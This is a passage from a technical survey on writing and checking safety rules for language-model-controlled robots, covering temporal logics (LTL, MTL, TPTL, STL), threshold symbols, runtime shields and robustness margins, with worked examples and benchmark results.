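Zhan and colleagues divide safety rules into bans on dangerous states, requirements on order, and time limits. In one of their kitchen examples, software can check from the plan alone that an oven, once on, is eventually off: G(OvenOn → F OvenOff). It cannot check that kitchen paper is never near the hot oven, because the plan does not specify where everything is. For time limits, such as turning the stove off within ten minutes, they point to metric temporal logic. They also note that what one can verify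 depends on the simulator, since checking limits on force or heat exposure requires detailed physics and checking deadlines requires accurate timekeeping.

At the translation level, human experts wrote the correct formulas, and software tested whether each model's formula was logically equivalent to the experts'. Ordering rules, which LTL expresses best, were also the easiest to translate. In the detailed results, which cover models from 2025, GPT-5 matched the experts on 99.3% of the ordering rules but only 36.7% of the rules about states, while Claude Sonnet 4 matched them on 96.8% and 74.4%. The models had more trouble with conditional bans, such as "if the stove is on, no paper may be nearby", than with unconditional ones.

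At the plan level, the agents wrote five plans for each task in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, and software checked the plans against the LTL rules. At the trajectory level, Zhan and colleagues used AI2-THOR, a simulator that tracks objects' positions and collisions. They built 211 scenes containing hazards and ran each task five times. The software merged the runs into a tree and checked it with computation tree logic (CTL), a related logic that can require a rule to hold on every branch.

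| Model | Safe plans | Safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 67.3% |

The two columns come from different simulators and different tasks, so the drop can't be read as the share of danger that plan-level LTL misses. Task length alone has a large effect. In the trajectory tests, GPT-5 was safe in 86.4% of runs on the 120 short tasks and in 10.3% on the 91 long ones. The drop therefore also reflects harder tasks, hazards that the researchers planted, and mistakes in execution. Measuring expressiveness on its own would require checking the same runs twice, once with command symbols and once with physical ones.

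Individual cases are better evidence. In one run, the robot follows a plan that looked safe: it picks up a wine bottle and then opens an overhead cabinet, and the two collide. Reversing the order may not help, because the open cabinet door may then block the way to the bottle. Whether there is a collision depends on the path of the arm, which the names of the two actions do not specify. In another run, the robot has to put a kettle full of water on a stove. The rule requires at least 0.5 units of distance from a phone, so either the controller has to choose a stove far enough away or the plan has to include moving the phone first.

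The candle tasks show how a crude rule can fail. A robot has to carry a lit candle to a shelf or counter without bringing it within 0.5 m of anything flammable. In 100 runs across 20 such tasks, GPT-5 never produced a trajectory that was both successful and safe. Zhan and colleagues then added a shield that puts the candle out whenever the robot is holding it and sees a flammable object nearby. This rescued some runs but failed on most of the candle tasks, partly because the robot did not always see the flammable towel or paper. The shield would also prevent the robot from completing any task that needs a burning candle for light. A better controller would clear away the flammable objects or find a safe spot where the candle still lights the table.

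The formal check is still useful despite these limits. Zhan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its behaviour in up to three rounds, using feedback from either SENTINEL or a second copy of the model acting as judge. SENTINEL's feedback raised trajectory safety by 10.8 percentage points and the judge's by 5.2. The judge had missed nearly 83% of the unsafe trajectories. A trial with a real tabletop arm also shows that a rule written in symbols without physical quantities can catch a physical danger. Someone had left an aluminium can in a microwave, and the rule against running the microwave with metal inside required no measurement.

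SENTINEL can find violations but cannot prove that there are none, because it checks only the runs it has sampled. For velocity bounds and force thresholds, Zhan and colleagues propose adding signal temporal logic once the robot's controllers produce detailed records of motion. The 0.5 m rule for the candle did not need this extension. AI2-THOR reports where objects are, so the software could turn the distance into a symbol, CLOSE, that is true or false at each step.

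## Adding force, speed and distance thresholds as symbols

A defender of LTL can point to CLOSE and reply that the logic was never the problem. LTL does not restrict what a symbol may stand for. If a symbol stands for "contact force is above 140 N", then

G ¬force_above_140N

is ordinary LTL, and the same kind of automaton that checked the handover rule can check it.

The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes a labelling as dividing the robot's possible states into groups that share the same labels. A threshold symbol adds a boundary, here one that separates the 30 N handover from the 300 N one.

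Adding a threshold symbol works wherever a missing symbol was the only problem. It also works for the force limit if the rule-writer accepts a limit of 140 N from the first moment of contact. But something still has to decide, at each step, whether the symbol is true. The symbols can be enriched in three ways, which differ in who or what makes that decision and when.

### Thresholds on measured signals

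The most direct way to turn a measurement into a symbol is to compare it with a number. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) uses this method to test neural networks that control robot arms in simulated kitchens and on simulated tabletops. Its software reads the simulator's state 20 times per simulated second and computes 52 symbols from it. For example, a released object counts as settled if something suitable supports it, it moves at less than 0.05 m/s relative to that support, it turns at less than 0.25 rad/s, and the gripper is more than 1 cm away. LTL rules combine the symbols, for instance to require that every released object settle. Huang and colleagues found that robots could complete a task while breaking such rules.

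Most of the work went into the labelling. Contact readings flicker, so a grasp can seem to end for one frame while the object never leaves the gripper. The software therefore waits for five frames, or a quarter of a second, before it changes the symbol for "grasped". The collision rule counts a forbidden contact, however hard it is, only if it lasts more than 20 frames, which is one second. The rule therefore ignores a hard blow that lasts half a second but counts a light touch that lasts two seconds. That may be tolerable for cupboards and pans, but for a worker's hand it would miss the impacts that the 280 N limit covers. Huang and colleagues varied seven thresholds, and only the 20-frame threshold changed how well the software agreed with human reviewers.

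An impact can peak and fade between two frames 50 ms apart, so the labelling should compare the force threshold with the highest force since the previous frame.

SafeManip's software computes its symbols from a recording after the run, while a monitor on a real robot can compute them during the motion. Before the motion, a force symbol has no value unless a model predicts the contact, and handover(part) contains little of the information such a model needs. The collision formula in ISO/TS 15066 needs the speed at impact, so software first has to plan or simulate the arm's movement. Even then, the prediction may be wrong. Kirschner and colleagues measured 427 N instead of the predicted 280 N. The symbol "force is above 280 N" would have been false in the check and true on the robot, so the plan would have passed the check.

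### Commands with bounded arguments

The rule-writer can avoid prediction by putting the quantity into the command. The language model then has to write goto(worker, slow) or goto(worker, fast) instead of goto(worker), and the rule G ¬goto(worker, fast) simply bans one command. This extends the earlier idea of a separate gentle_handover.

Rodríguez and Sánchez's *SafeTap*, presented at the KR conference in 2026, does this systematically for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model turns an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits. Two bits select the gait, four select a speed level from 0 to 15, and the rest cover foot contacts, turning, crouching and jumping.

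The language model fixes the truth value when it writes the command, so a checker can read it before the robot moves. However, as with gentle_handover, the controller may not carry out the command as written. The method also works only for quantities that the robot sets. The distance to a worker depends partly on where the worker walks, so no argument of goto can determine it.

### From a grid of bands to one comparison

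Single thresholds also work poorly when a limit depends on a second quantity, as the protective separation distance depends on the arm's speed. If the rule-writer divides speeds up to 1 m/s and distances up to 2 m into ten bands each, there are 100 combinations to allow or forbid. Because the symbols identify only the band and not the exact value, a safe rule must assume the highest speed and the shortest distance in each combination. For the mobile arm, this forbids 43 of the 100 combinations, including some that are partly or mostly safe.

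A finer grid is more accurate, but halving the width of the bands in both sets quadruples the number of combinations. The table shows the distance each version requires when the arm approaches at 0.42 m/s.

| Version of the rule | Combinations | Required distance at 0.42 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 speed bands, 10 distance bands | 100 | 0.80 m |
| 20 of each | 400 | 0.70 m |
| 40 of each | 1,600 | 0.65 m |
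| One arithmetic comparison | None | 0.63 m |

Four clauses, such as G(faster_than_0.3 → ¬closer_than_0.8), cover all 43 forbidden combinations because the required distance always grows with speed. Using four clauses makes the rule easier to write but no more precise. Stopping distance also depends on the load, and adding ten load bands would increase the number of combinations from 100 to 1,000.

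The last row of the table needs no bands. With d for the distance and v for the speed at each step, the rule is

G(approaching → d ≥ 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v²)

This is a formula of LTL modulo theories, which replaces symbols with statements in a mathematical theory such as arithmetic. The checker compares the two numbers itself after getting them from sensors or a prediction.

A programmer could get the same verdicts in plain LTL by moving the calculation into the labelling and using a single symbol, too_close, in the formula. That is enough for checking one given trace, but readers of the formula can no longer see the limit, and software can no longer reason about it. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* gives the example G(x > 5) ∧ F(x < 0), which no trace can satisfy. If the two comparisons are replaced with unexplained symbols, as in G p ∧ F q, software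 cannot detect the conflict. An engineer with a long list of safety rules would want to know if two of them contradict each other.

No algorithm can decide, for every formula of the full logic, whether some trace satisfies it. Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023), in *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)*, prove that the question is decidable for formulas that never compare values from different steps, provided the underlying theory is decidable. The separation rule makes no such comparison, but a limit on acceleration does if the software has to work out acceleration from speed. At 20 steps per second, a limit of 1.5 m/s² means that the speed may change by at most 0.075 m/s from one step to the next. The undecidability does not affect a checker with a recorded trace, since it only has to subtract one speed from the other.

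### Shields that correct numbers

When software can reason about the arithmetic in a rule, it can also repair a command that breaks the rule. A shield is a program that sits between a planner and a robot and replaces unsafe outputs as they arrive. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build one from arithmetic rules. Before deployment, software replaces each comparison with a true-or-false symbol and adds constraints specifying which combinations of symbols are possible. A standard LTL tool can then compute a safe strategy. At each step of the run, the shield checks which symbols are true for the current numbers. If the proposed output is unsafe, a solver finds a replacement number that makes a safe combination true.

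In one of their examples, x is an input from the environment and y is the system's output. If x is below 10, y must be above 9 at the next step. If x is 10 or more, y must be at most x at the same step. Suppose x was 5 at the last step and is 10 now, and the system proposes y = 11. Now y must be above 9 because of the earlier input and at most 10 because of the current one. The only safe whole number is 10, so the shield changes 11 to 10. Where several values are safe, it can choose the one closest to the proposal.

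SafeTap applies this method to commands from a language model. Besides the 17 bits of the command, the shield receives 20 bits from the robot's sensors, which give the type of terrain, the slope, the distance to an obstacle, the wind, the battery level and whether something has disturbed the robot. Rodríguez and Sánchez's first example of a rule is that the robot must never gallop on slippery terrain, or in symbols:

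G(terrain = slippery → gait ≠ gallop)

Other rules cap the speed at level 3 on slippery terrain, forbid galloping on steep slopes, and forbid jumping when the battery is low.

Each field has a fixed number of bits, so there are finitely many combinations of command and surroundings. The synthesis problem therefore reduces to synthesis for ordinary LTL, which is decidable. Listing the combinations would be impractical, since 37 bits allow about 137 billion of them, so the rules are still written as comparisons such as "speed ≤ 3".

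Fixed-width arithmetic wraps around, which can make a rule pass when it should fail. In four bits, 15 + 1 is 0 and 2 − 3 is 15, so a rule that requires "obstacle distance minus 3" to be above 5 would pass when the obstacle is at distance 2. Writing the rule as "obstacle distance above 8" avoids the problem.

Rodríguez and Sánchez tested the shield on four simulated robots, with 120 runs of 20 seconds each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the instructions and, in some tests, also wrote them.

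| Source of instructions | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Language model | 560 | 0 |
| Language model that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

The shield took about 0.1 ms per step, well within the 20 ms available. It also made the robots slower. In a separate test with odd instructions such as "Show us how nervous you are", their average speed fell from about 11 to 7.

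The zeros mainly confirm that the software works, because the construction guarantees that the shielded robot obeys the rules and the experiment counts violations of those same rules. Obeying the rules may not keep a robot on its feet. In the test with odd instructions, Rodríguez and Sánchez counted between 17 and 36 instability events for each unshielded robot but give no figure for the shielded ones. They also list sensor noise, contact dynamics and the rounding of physical quantities among the problems to solve before the method moves to a real robot. For example, the shield will let the robot gallop on a wet floor if the sensors report the floor as flat.

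### Speed limits as training goals

Researchers also use threshold symbols to train controllers. In *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) define every symbol as a statement g(s) > 0, where g is a function of the robot's physical state s. One of their example formulas requires the robot always to stay clear of obstacles and keep every joint's angle and speed below a limit. In the formulas they trained on, a simulated cart that balances a pole must always stay below 10 m/s, and walking robots must keep their bodies above a minimum height while they speed up and then stop.

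A yes-or-no verdict gives a failing controller no information about how close it came to succeeding. During training, Bozkurt and colleagues therefore replace each symbol with a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))), which is one half at the threshold and approaches 0 or 1 on either side. On the cart task, learning methods that could use this smooth signal reached a score above 0.8 within 20 million steps, while one of the two standard methods had learned nothing useful after 100 million. The score runs from 0 to 1 and approximates the probability of satisfying the formula, so 0.8 is good for a learning experiment but far too low for a safety rule that must always hold.

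In *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) address the separate risk that the training code does not match the logic. Their basic statements compare two real-valued quantities at a step, as the separation rule does. They used a proof assistant to verify the function that penalises violations, then generated the code from the verified definition.

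### What is still missing

None of these additions lets LTL measure elapsed time. SafeManip has a five-second deadline for a released object to settle. Software outside the formula counts 100 frames and then makes a timeout symbol true, and the formula requires the object to settle before that happens. The same method would express the mobile arm's two-second limit for opening the gripper, or the drop from 280 N to 140 N after half a second of contact. In each case the duration is in the labelling, so a person who reviews only the formulas will not see it.

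The margin is also missing, even with an arithmetic comparison, because d ≥ 0.63 is equally true at 0.64 m and at 3 m. The numbers needed to calculate the margin are now available, but LTL's true-or-false verdict doesn't include them.

Margins can be defined in a logic without time intervals. Gautam, Das and Jagtap (2024) use such a logic, a version of LTL, to plan paths for a wheeled robot and a drone in "RRT* Based Optimal Trajectory Generation with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications". Each basic statement requires some function of the state to be below a constant, and its margin is the constant minus the function's value. The margin of an "always" formula is the smallest margin along the path, and that of an "eventually" formula is the largest.

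Bozkurt and colleagues prefer automata to such scores for learning, arguing that a score depends on the whole trajectory. In their largest task, the trajectory has 1,024 steps of 37 numbers each, while the automaton has four states. This comparison overstates the difference for rules as simple as "always" and "eventually", because Gautam and colleagues update the score for such rules from one running minimum or maximum.

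Some tasks need both time limits and a measure of how far the robot is from a threshold. In *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026), a simulated arm shares a table with a person, picks up a part and hands it over. The specification requires the arm to pick up the part within a one-second window and hand it over in a later one. Its basic statements measure how far the arm is from the limits on distance and speed.

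## Stating deadlines with metric temporal logics

A kitchen robot might have the rule "once the hob is on, it is off within 600 seconds". Zhan and colleagues give a ten-minute limit of this kind as a precaution against fire. The closest LTL formula is

G(switch_on(hob) → F switch_off(hob))

The operator F puts no limit on the delay, so a switch-off after three hours satisfies the formula just as one after three minutes does. Safety Chip has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues give their translating model examples such as "if you switch on A, you have to switch it off later", but none of the available operators can express how much later.

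Counting steps cannot enforce a deadline in seconds when steps vary in duration. In the plan below, the switch-off comes four steps after the switch-on. The table shows when each command starts on two days. On the second day, a trolley blocks the corridor for 300 s in each direction.

| Command | Clear corridor | Blocked corridor |
|---|---|---|
| switch_on(hob) | 0 s | 0 s |
| goto(pantry) | 5 s | 5 s |
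| pick(lid) | 60 s | 360 s |
| goto(hob) | 70 s | 370 s |
| switch_off(hob) | 125 s | 725 s |

A limit of four steps accepts both days and a limit of three rejects both, so no step limit accepts the safe day and rejects the unsafe one.

Some tests of language-model agents still set deadlines in steps. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark of household and other everyday hazards, has rules such as turning off the stove within two steps. Every agent tested kept these limits less often than it kept rules about order or forbidden states. *SafeMind* suggests that the models miscount steps, and that a step in a high-level plan does not match a step in the list of actions. "Fetch the oil" is one step in a plan but may become several actions, so the same behaviour can meet a two-step limit at one level and break it at the other. On tasks with explicit rules of all kinds, GPT-4o was safe in 89.7% of cases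 on its own, but in only 37.6% inside MLDT, an agent that breaks a task down at three levels. Safety was judged by GPT-4 rather than a logic checker, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

### A fixed tick

LTL can express the deadline if every step lasts equally long. The labelling then records the true symbols at a fixed interval, called a tick, instead of once per command. With one tick per second, "next" means "one second later", and the formula

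hob_off ∨ X(hob_off ∨ X(hob_off ∨ …))

holds if the hob is off now or goes off within as many seconds as there are X operators. A limit of 600 seconds needs 600 of them, each nested inside the one before.

The shortest relevant event determines the tick length, and the formula's depth is the number of ticks in the longest deadline. A robot that must also notice a half-second contact might need 20 ticks per second, as in SafeManip, and the hob rule would then have 12,000 levels. Ticks also round the times. With one-second ticks, if the hob comes on just after one tick and goes off just before another, a measured delay of 600 seconds may actually be almost 601.

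Software can generate such a formula, and its automaton is small. The automaton only has to track the oldest unanswered request, because an answer in time for that request is in time for all later ones. For "answered within k ticks", k states record the age of the oldest request, one state means no request is outstanding, and one means the rule is broken. The hob rule therefore needs 602 states.

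A rule with an exact delay can need a much larger automaton. Suppose one arm puts parts on a conveyor and a second arm must lift each part exactly 30 ticks later. The automaton's state must record, for each of the last 30 ticks, whether a part went onto the belt. A delay of k ticks allows 2^k such histories.

A deterministic automaton needs a different state for each history of k ticks. Any two different histories differ at some tick where one has a request and the other does not. Suppose both continue for k ticks with no new requests, and with answers only where the history without that request needs them. The history with the extra request then breaks the rule and the other satisfies it, so the automaton must have been in different states after the first k ticks. For k = 30, that makes at least 1,073,741,824 states. A program that watches the conveyor can store the same information in 30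 bits, so the number of states is mainly a problem for tools that write out the whole automaton in advance.

### Metric temporal logic

A metric temporal logic (MTL) formula includes the time limit as a number. This requires a timed word, which is a sequence of pairs (σ_0, τ_0)(σ_1, τ_1)…, where σ_i is the set of symbols true at position i and τ_i is the time stamp. Time stamps start at 0 and never decrease.

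The grammar is that of LTL, except that "until" carries a time interval I. At position i, φ U_I ψ holds if there is a position j ≥ i such that

- ψ holds at j;
- the elapsed time τ_j − τ_i lies in I;
- φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

As before, F_I φ abbreviates "true U_I φ", and G_I φ abbreviates ¬F_I ¬φ. Operators without an interval have no time limit and work as in LTL. The "until" used here matches the LTL definition given earlier. *On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL* (Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey) uses a stricter version in which j must come after i.

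Writing F≤600 for "within 600 seconds", the hob rule becomes

G(switch_on(hob) → F≤600 switch_off(hob))

The formula is true when the corridor is clear and the elapsed time is 125 s, but false when the corridor is blocked and the elapsed time is 725 s. However, a check before the robot moves has to predict these times, and if it assumed a clear corridor, it would pass the plan on both days.

The mobile arm's deadlines take several forms. The simplest is a response limit, such as the two seconds that the gripper has to open after the worker grasps the part:

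G(grasp → F≤2 open)

A minimum dwell requires something to last. The handover rule could not allow for the time the screwdriver takes to stop turning. If that takes at most five seconds, MTL can forbid a handover until they have passed:

G(switch_off(tool) → G≤5 ¬handover(part))

Other tasks have a time window. Suppose the arm clamps two glued parts together and must let go no sooner than 60 seconds and no later than 90 seconds afterwards:

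G(clamp → (¬release U[60 s, 90 s] release))

The "until" is needed because the shorter F[60 s, 90 s] release would also accept an arm that let go after 20 seconds and issued another release command after 70.

Formulas can also nest time limits. *Optimal Mission Planner with Timed Temporal Logic Constraints* (2015) describes the pattern F_I G_J φ, which requires a condition to become true within one interval and then stay true for another. For example, F≤60 G≤30 docked requires the robot to dock within a minute and remain docked for half a minute.

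### Events or continuous time

The definition above evaluates a formula only at the positions of the timed word, which is called event-based or pointwise semantics. Continuous semantics evaluates it at every moment, including moments when no event occurs. A robot can therefore count as safe under one semantics and unsafe under the other.

Suppose the robot must look at the hob at least every ten minutes:

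G F≤600 look

The robot looks at the hob at 0, 500 and 1,200 seconds, and the word contains no other events. "Look" is true at all three positions, so F≤600 look is also true at each of them, and under event-based semantics the robot obeyed the rule. Yet it left the hob unwatched for 700 seconds. In continuous time the formula must also hold at 501 seconds, when the next look is 699 seconds away, so the robot violated the rule. With an event-based tool, the rule-writer can add a tick to the word every second so that the formula is also checked at 501 seconds.

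Bouyer and colleagues give a shorter example, the word (a, 0)(a, 1.1)(b, 2), in which b happens at 2 seconds. The formula F=2 b is true in both semantics. F=1 F=1 b refers to the same moment in two one-second steps, but it is true only in continuous time, because the other semantics requires an event at 1 second and there is none. So a rewriting that preserves a formula's meaning in one semantics can change its truth value in the other.

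Continuous time can also lose information. Suppose a log gives both switch_off(tool) and handover(part) the time stamp 12 s. The event-based word still lists them in order, but in continuous time both are true at the same moment, so a safe handover and an unsafe one look the same. Foughali (2026), in *Revisiting the expressiveness of Metric Temporal Logic*, proves that once events can share a time stamp, each semantics can express properties that the other cannot, and proposes a mixed semantics that includes both. The proof corrects a side result of Bouyer and colleagues, who had found continuous MTL strictly more expressive. A simpler precaution for a robot is to record times finely enough that events whose order matters never share a stamp.

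### Exact delays and named clocks

Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is MTL without exact delays, so it allows F[29 s, 31 s] but not F=30. In continuous time, any number of events can fit into 30 seconds, so a machine that checks exact delays might have to store any number of them. Forbidding exact delays makes automatic verification much easier, and a robot engineer loses little because no arm repeats a movement with exactly the same timing.

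Most tools also restrict exact delays. According to *MightyPPL* (2026), MightyL and the original version of MightyPPL, which turn MITL formulas into automata with clocks, do not allow them, and Tempora allows them only at the outermost level of a formula. However, *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (2026) uses the name MITL more loosely, for a logic over whole ticks whose definition permits an interval of a single tick.

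Timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) adds named clocks to temporal logic. In x.φ, the clock x starts from zero, and φ can later compare its value with a number. Every MTL formula has a TPTL equivalent. For example, F≤2 open is equivalent to x.F(open ∧ x ≤ 2).

The named clock helps when several events share one limit. Suppose that after the worker grasps the part, the arm must stop pulling and then open its gripper, all within two seconds. In TPTL this is

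G(grasp → x.F(stop ∧ F(open ∧ x ≤ 2)))

MTL measures time separately for each operator, so a formula has to divide the two seconds between the events. F≤2(stop ∧ F≤2 open) is too lenient, since it accepts an arm that stops after 1.9 seconds and opens its gripper 1.9 seconds later. F≤1(stop ∧ F≤1 open) is too strict, since it rejects an arm that stops at 1.5 seconds and opens its gripper at 1.8 seconds.

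Bouyer and colleagues prove that under event-based semantics no MTL formula expresses the part of this rule that begins with x. For any MTL formula, they construct two timed words on which it has the same truth value, although only one word has the required events in time. In both words, no events occur until just before the two-second limit. Many events then follow, too closely spaced for a formula with those constants and that nesting depth to distinguish the two words.

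In continuous time, MTL can express the property as a choice of three cases:

- F≤1 stop ∧ F[1 s, 2 s] open: the arm stops in the first second and opens its gripper in the next;
- F≤1(stop ∧ F≤1 open): it stops in the first second and opens its gripper within a second of stopping;
- F≤1(F≤1 stop ∧ F=1 open): it does both in the next second.

The last case refers to the moment exactly one second before the gripper opens. There may be no event at that moment, so the translation fails under event-based semantics.

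TPTL is still more expressive in continuous time, but a different property shows it: the last of the events a and b in the first second is an a. For a robot, this could mean that one second after a collision alarm, the most recent brake command was "apply" and not "release". The formula, with the clock starting at the alarm, is

x.F(apply ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ G(x ≤ 1 → ¬release))

Operators that refer to the past help MTL express both examples, but they do not make it as expressive as TPTL. *On Expressive Powers of Timed Logics* (2011) shows this with a related property.

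For a rule-writer, TPTL is usually just more convenient than MTL. With 50 ms ticks, two seconds is 40 ticks, and an MTL formula can list every way to divide them between stopping and opening, but the TPTL version is much easier to read. Neither logic can express the condition for the grinder's toggle button, which needs an even number of presses. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) proves that even TPTL cannot express an evenness condition over a time interval, and introduces a richer logic that can.

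### Language models and timed rules

Researchers working on language models and robots have used MTL much less than LTL. In *TR2MTL*, for example, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) used language models to translate traffic rules for autonomous vehicles into MTL.

Zhan and colleagues left timed rules out of SENTINEL's tests because current household simulators lack the accurate clock needed to test deadlines. SENTINEL's safety percentages therefore don't show whether the robots would have switched anything off in time.

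*ProbGuard* (2025) monitors language-model agents and tries to predict violations. It avoids timed operators by defining an unsafe state, "stove on while agent away beyond threshold time", which ordinary temporal logic can then forbid. As with SafeManip's timeout symbol, the clock runs outside the formula. Without monitoring, ProbGuard's simulated household agent, which ran on GPT-4o mini, had an unsafe rate of about 41% across its safety rules in general, not only the timed ones.

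The 2015 mission planner and the 2026 reinforcement-learning method mentioned above both compute a robot's movements from timed formulas, but neither uses a language model. A language model could supply the formula if somebody checked the translation.

### Force and distance with a clock

Adding time stamps does not record how hard the robot presses. If every command in the 30 N and 300 N handovers starts at the same second on both days, the timed words are identical, so no metric temporal formula can distinguish them. The proof is the same as for LTL, except that the truth of φ U_I ψ also depends on the time stamps, which agree too. The same argument applies to an arm that passes a person at 0.6 m and one that passes at 0.4 m.

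Time stamps can partly constrain speed, because they record how long a movement took. If the worker is six metres away, a rule that goto(worker) must take at least 24 seconds limits the average speed to 0.25 m/s. But the arm could still cover the first five metres in 23 seconds and the last metre in one second, reaching the worker at about 1 m/s.

Of the eight hazards listed for the mobile arm, the missed deadline is therefore the only one that MTL can express and LTL cannot. Even then, the word must include the worker's grasp and the opening of the gripper. MTL still cannot express accumulated exposure, because it measures the time between two moments and does not add up separate sessions.

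Timed operators are more useful in combination with threshold symbols. The limit for contact with the hand is 280 N for the first half second and 140 N from then on. The first part is G ¬force_above_280N. The second is

G(contact_begins → ¬(contact U[0.5 s, ∞) (contact ∧ force_above_140N)))

This formula forbids force above 140 N once a contact has lasted half a second without a break. Anyone who reads the rules can now see both the force limits and the half second. Checking them, however, requires a word with force readings many times a second, since the whole contact may begin and end within a single handover(part).

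## Stating forces, speeds and distances with signal temporal logic

The rule for force on the hand still has its numbers only in the names of its symbols, so a reader has to trust that force_above_280N becomes true at 280 N and not at 300 N. The verdict still doesn't show how far the force was from the limit. Signal temporal logic (STL) solves both problems by putting the measured quantity into the formula. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL for checking records of quantities that vary continuously. Maler and Nickovic later used it on simulated memory chips, where the quantities are voltages.

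### Signals in place of symbols

An STL formula refers to a trace, which gives the value of every signal at every moment. For the mobile arm, the signals might be the contact force f, the speed v and the distance d to the nearest person. A basic statement has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for the current values of the signals and h is a function that turns them into one number. "The force is at most 280 N" becomes 280 − f ≥ 0. Since h can combine signals, the separation rule is also a single basic statement:

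d − (0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v²) ≥ 0

A basic statement holds at time t if the function h, applied to the signal values at t, gives zero or more. The rest of the grammar is the same as MITL's, and the operators keep their meaning in continuous time. For example, φ U_I ψ requires ψ at some moment in the interval I and φ at every moment until then. STL has no "next" operator because continuous time has no next moment.

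Many tools use a version of the logic for sampled traces, in which the intervals count samples. In either version, the formula contains numbers without units, so whoever writes it has to convert the units first. An example in *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the limits 3048.0 and 102.89, which are 10,000 feet in metres and 200 knots in metres per second.

If the labelling supplies one symbol for each comparison in an STL formula, MTL in continuous time can accept and reject exactly the same traces. With STL, however, the formula itself shows the quantity and its limit, and software can calculate by how much a trace satisfies or violates the rule.

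### Robustness

Fainekos and Pappas defined this margin for MTL in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009). They treat every possible trace as a point in a space, where the distance between two traces is the largest difference between them at any moment. A formula divides the space into the set of traces that satisfy it and the set that violate it. A trace's margin is its distance from the set it is not in, and is negative if the trace violates the formula.

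Calculating that distance directly is rarely practical, so Fainekos and Pappas gave recursive rules that estimate it. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) restates those rules for STL. The estimate is called the robustness, written ρ.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | The value of h at t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | The smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
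| φ ∨ ψ | The larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ → ψ | The larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G_I φ | The smallest ρ(φ) in the interval |
| F_I φ | The largest ρ(φ) in the interval |
| φ U_I ψ | For each t′ in the interval, the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the lowest ρ(φ) before t′; then the largest of these results |

Only "until" needs an example. Suppose the gripper must hold the part with at least 10 N until the worker pulls with at least 5 N, which must happen within 3 s:

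(grip ≥ 10) U[0 s, 3 s] (pull ≥ 5)

Sampled once a second, the grip is 14, 13, 12 and 4 N, and the pull is 0, 2, 6 and 9 N.

| t′ | Pull margin at t′ | Lowest grip margin before t′ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −5 | None yet | −5 |
| 1 s | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| 2 s | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 s | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The largest value in the last column is 2, so the robustness is 2 N. The weak grip of 4 N at the end does not lower it, because the worker is already holding the part by then.

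A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the trace may do either. At exactly 0.25 m/s, for example, the arm satisfies "v ≤ 0.25" and violates "v < 0.25", but the robustness is zero for both formulas. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) also treats zero as inconclusive, and describes these minimum-and-maximum rules as the version most often used in testing and monitoring.

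If the robustness has magnitude r, no error smaller than r in the values of h can change the verdict. For the rule G(f ≤ 280), a predicted peak of 30 N gives a robustness of 250 N, and a predicted peak of 279 N gives 1 N. The largest force that Kirschner and colleagues measured was 147 N above the prediction. To allow for an error that large, an engineer can require a robustness above 147 N, which keeps the predicted peak below 133 N.

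The recursive rules sometimes understate the true margin. In an example adapted from Fainekos and Pappas, a robot in a corridor must always be in zone A, which runs from −1 m to 2 m, or in zone B, which runs from −2 m to 1 m. A robot at 0 would have to move 2 m to leave both zones. The recursive rules use the distance to the nearest edge of each zone separately, which is 1 m in both cases, so they give a margin of 1 m. Understating the margin errs on the safe side. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the calculated margin is exact for satisfied formulas that use only "and" and "always".

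### Four samples of an approach

Suppose that for 3 s the mobile arm must keep to 0.25 m/s whenever a person is closer than 1.09 m, the separation distance for an arm at full speed:

G[0 s, 3 s](d < 1.09 → v ≤ 0.25)

By the rule for implication, the value at each step is the larger of the two margins, d − 1.09 and 0.25 − v, because the arm only has to be far enough away or slow enough.

| Time | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | d − 1.09 | 0.25 − v | Step value |
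|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.41 | −0.75 | 0.41 |
| 1 s | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.11 |
| 2 s | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 s | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.39 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

"Always" takes the smallest value across the steps, so the robustness is −0.05. The third sample breaks the rule because the arm is closer than 1.09 m and moving 0.05 m/s too fast.

The samples are a second apart, so the true figure may be worse. If distance and speed changed at a constant rate between samples, then after about 1.77 s the arm was 0.97 m away and moving at 0.37 m/s, and both margins were −0.12, more than twice as bad as the worst margin in the table.

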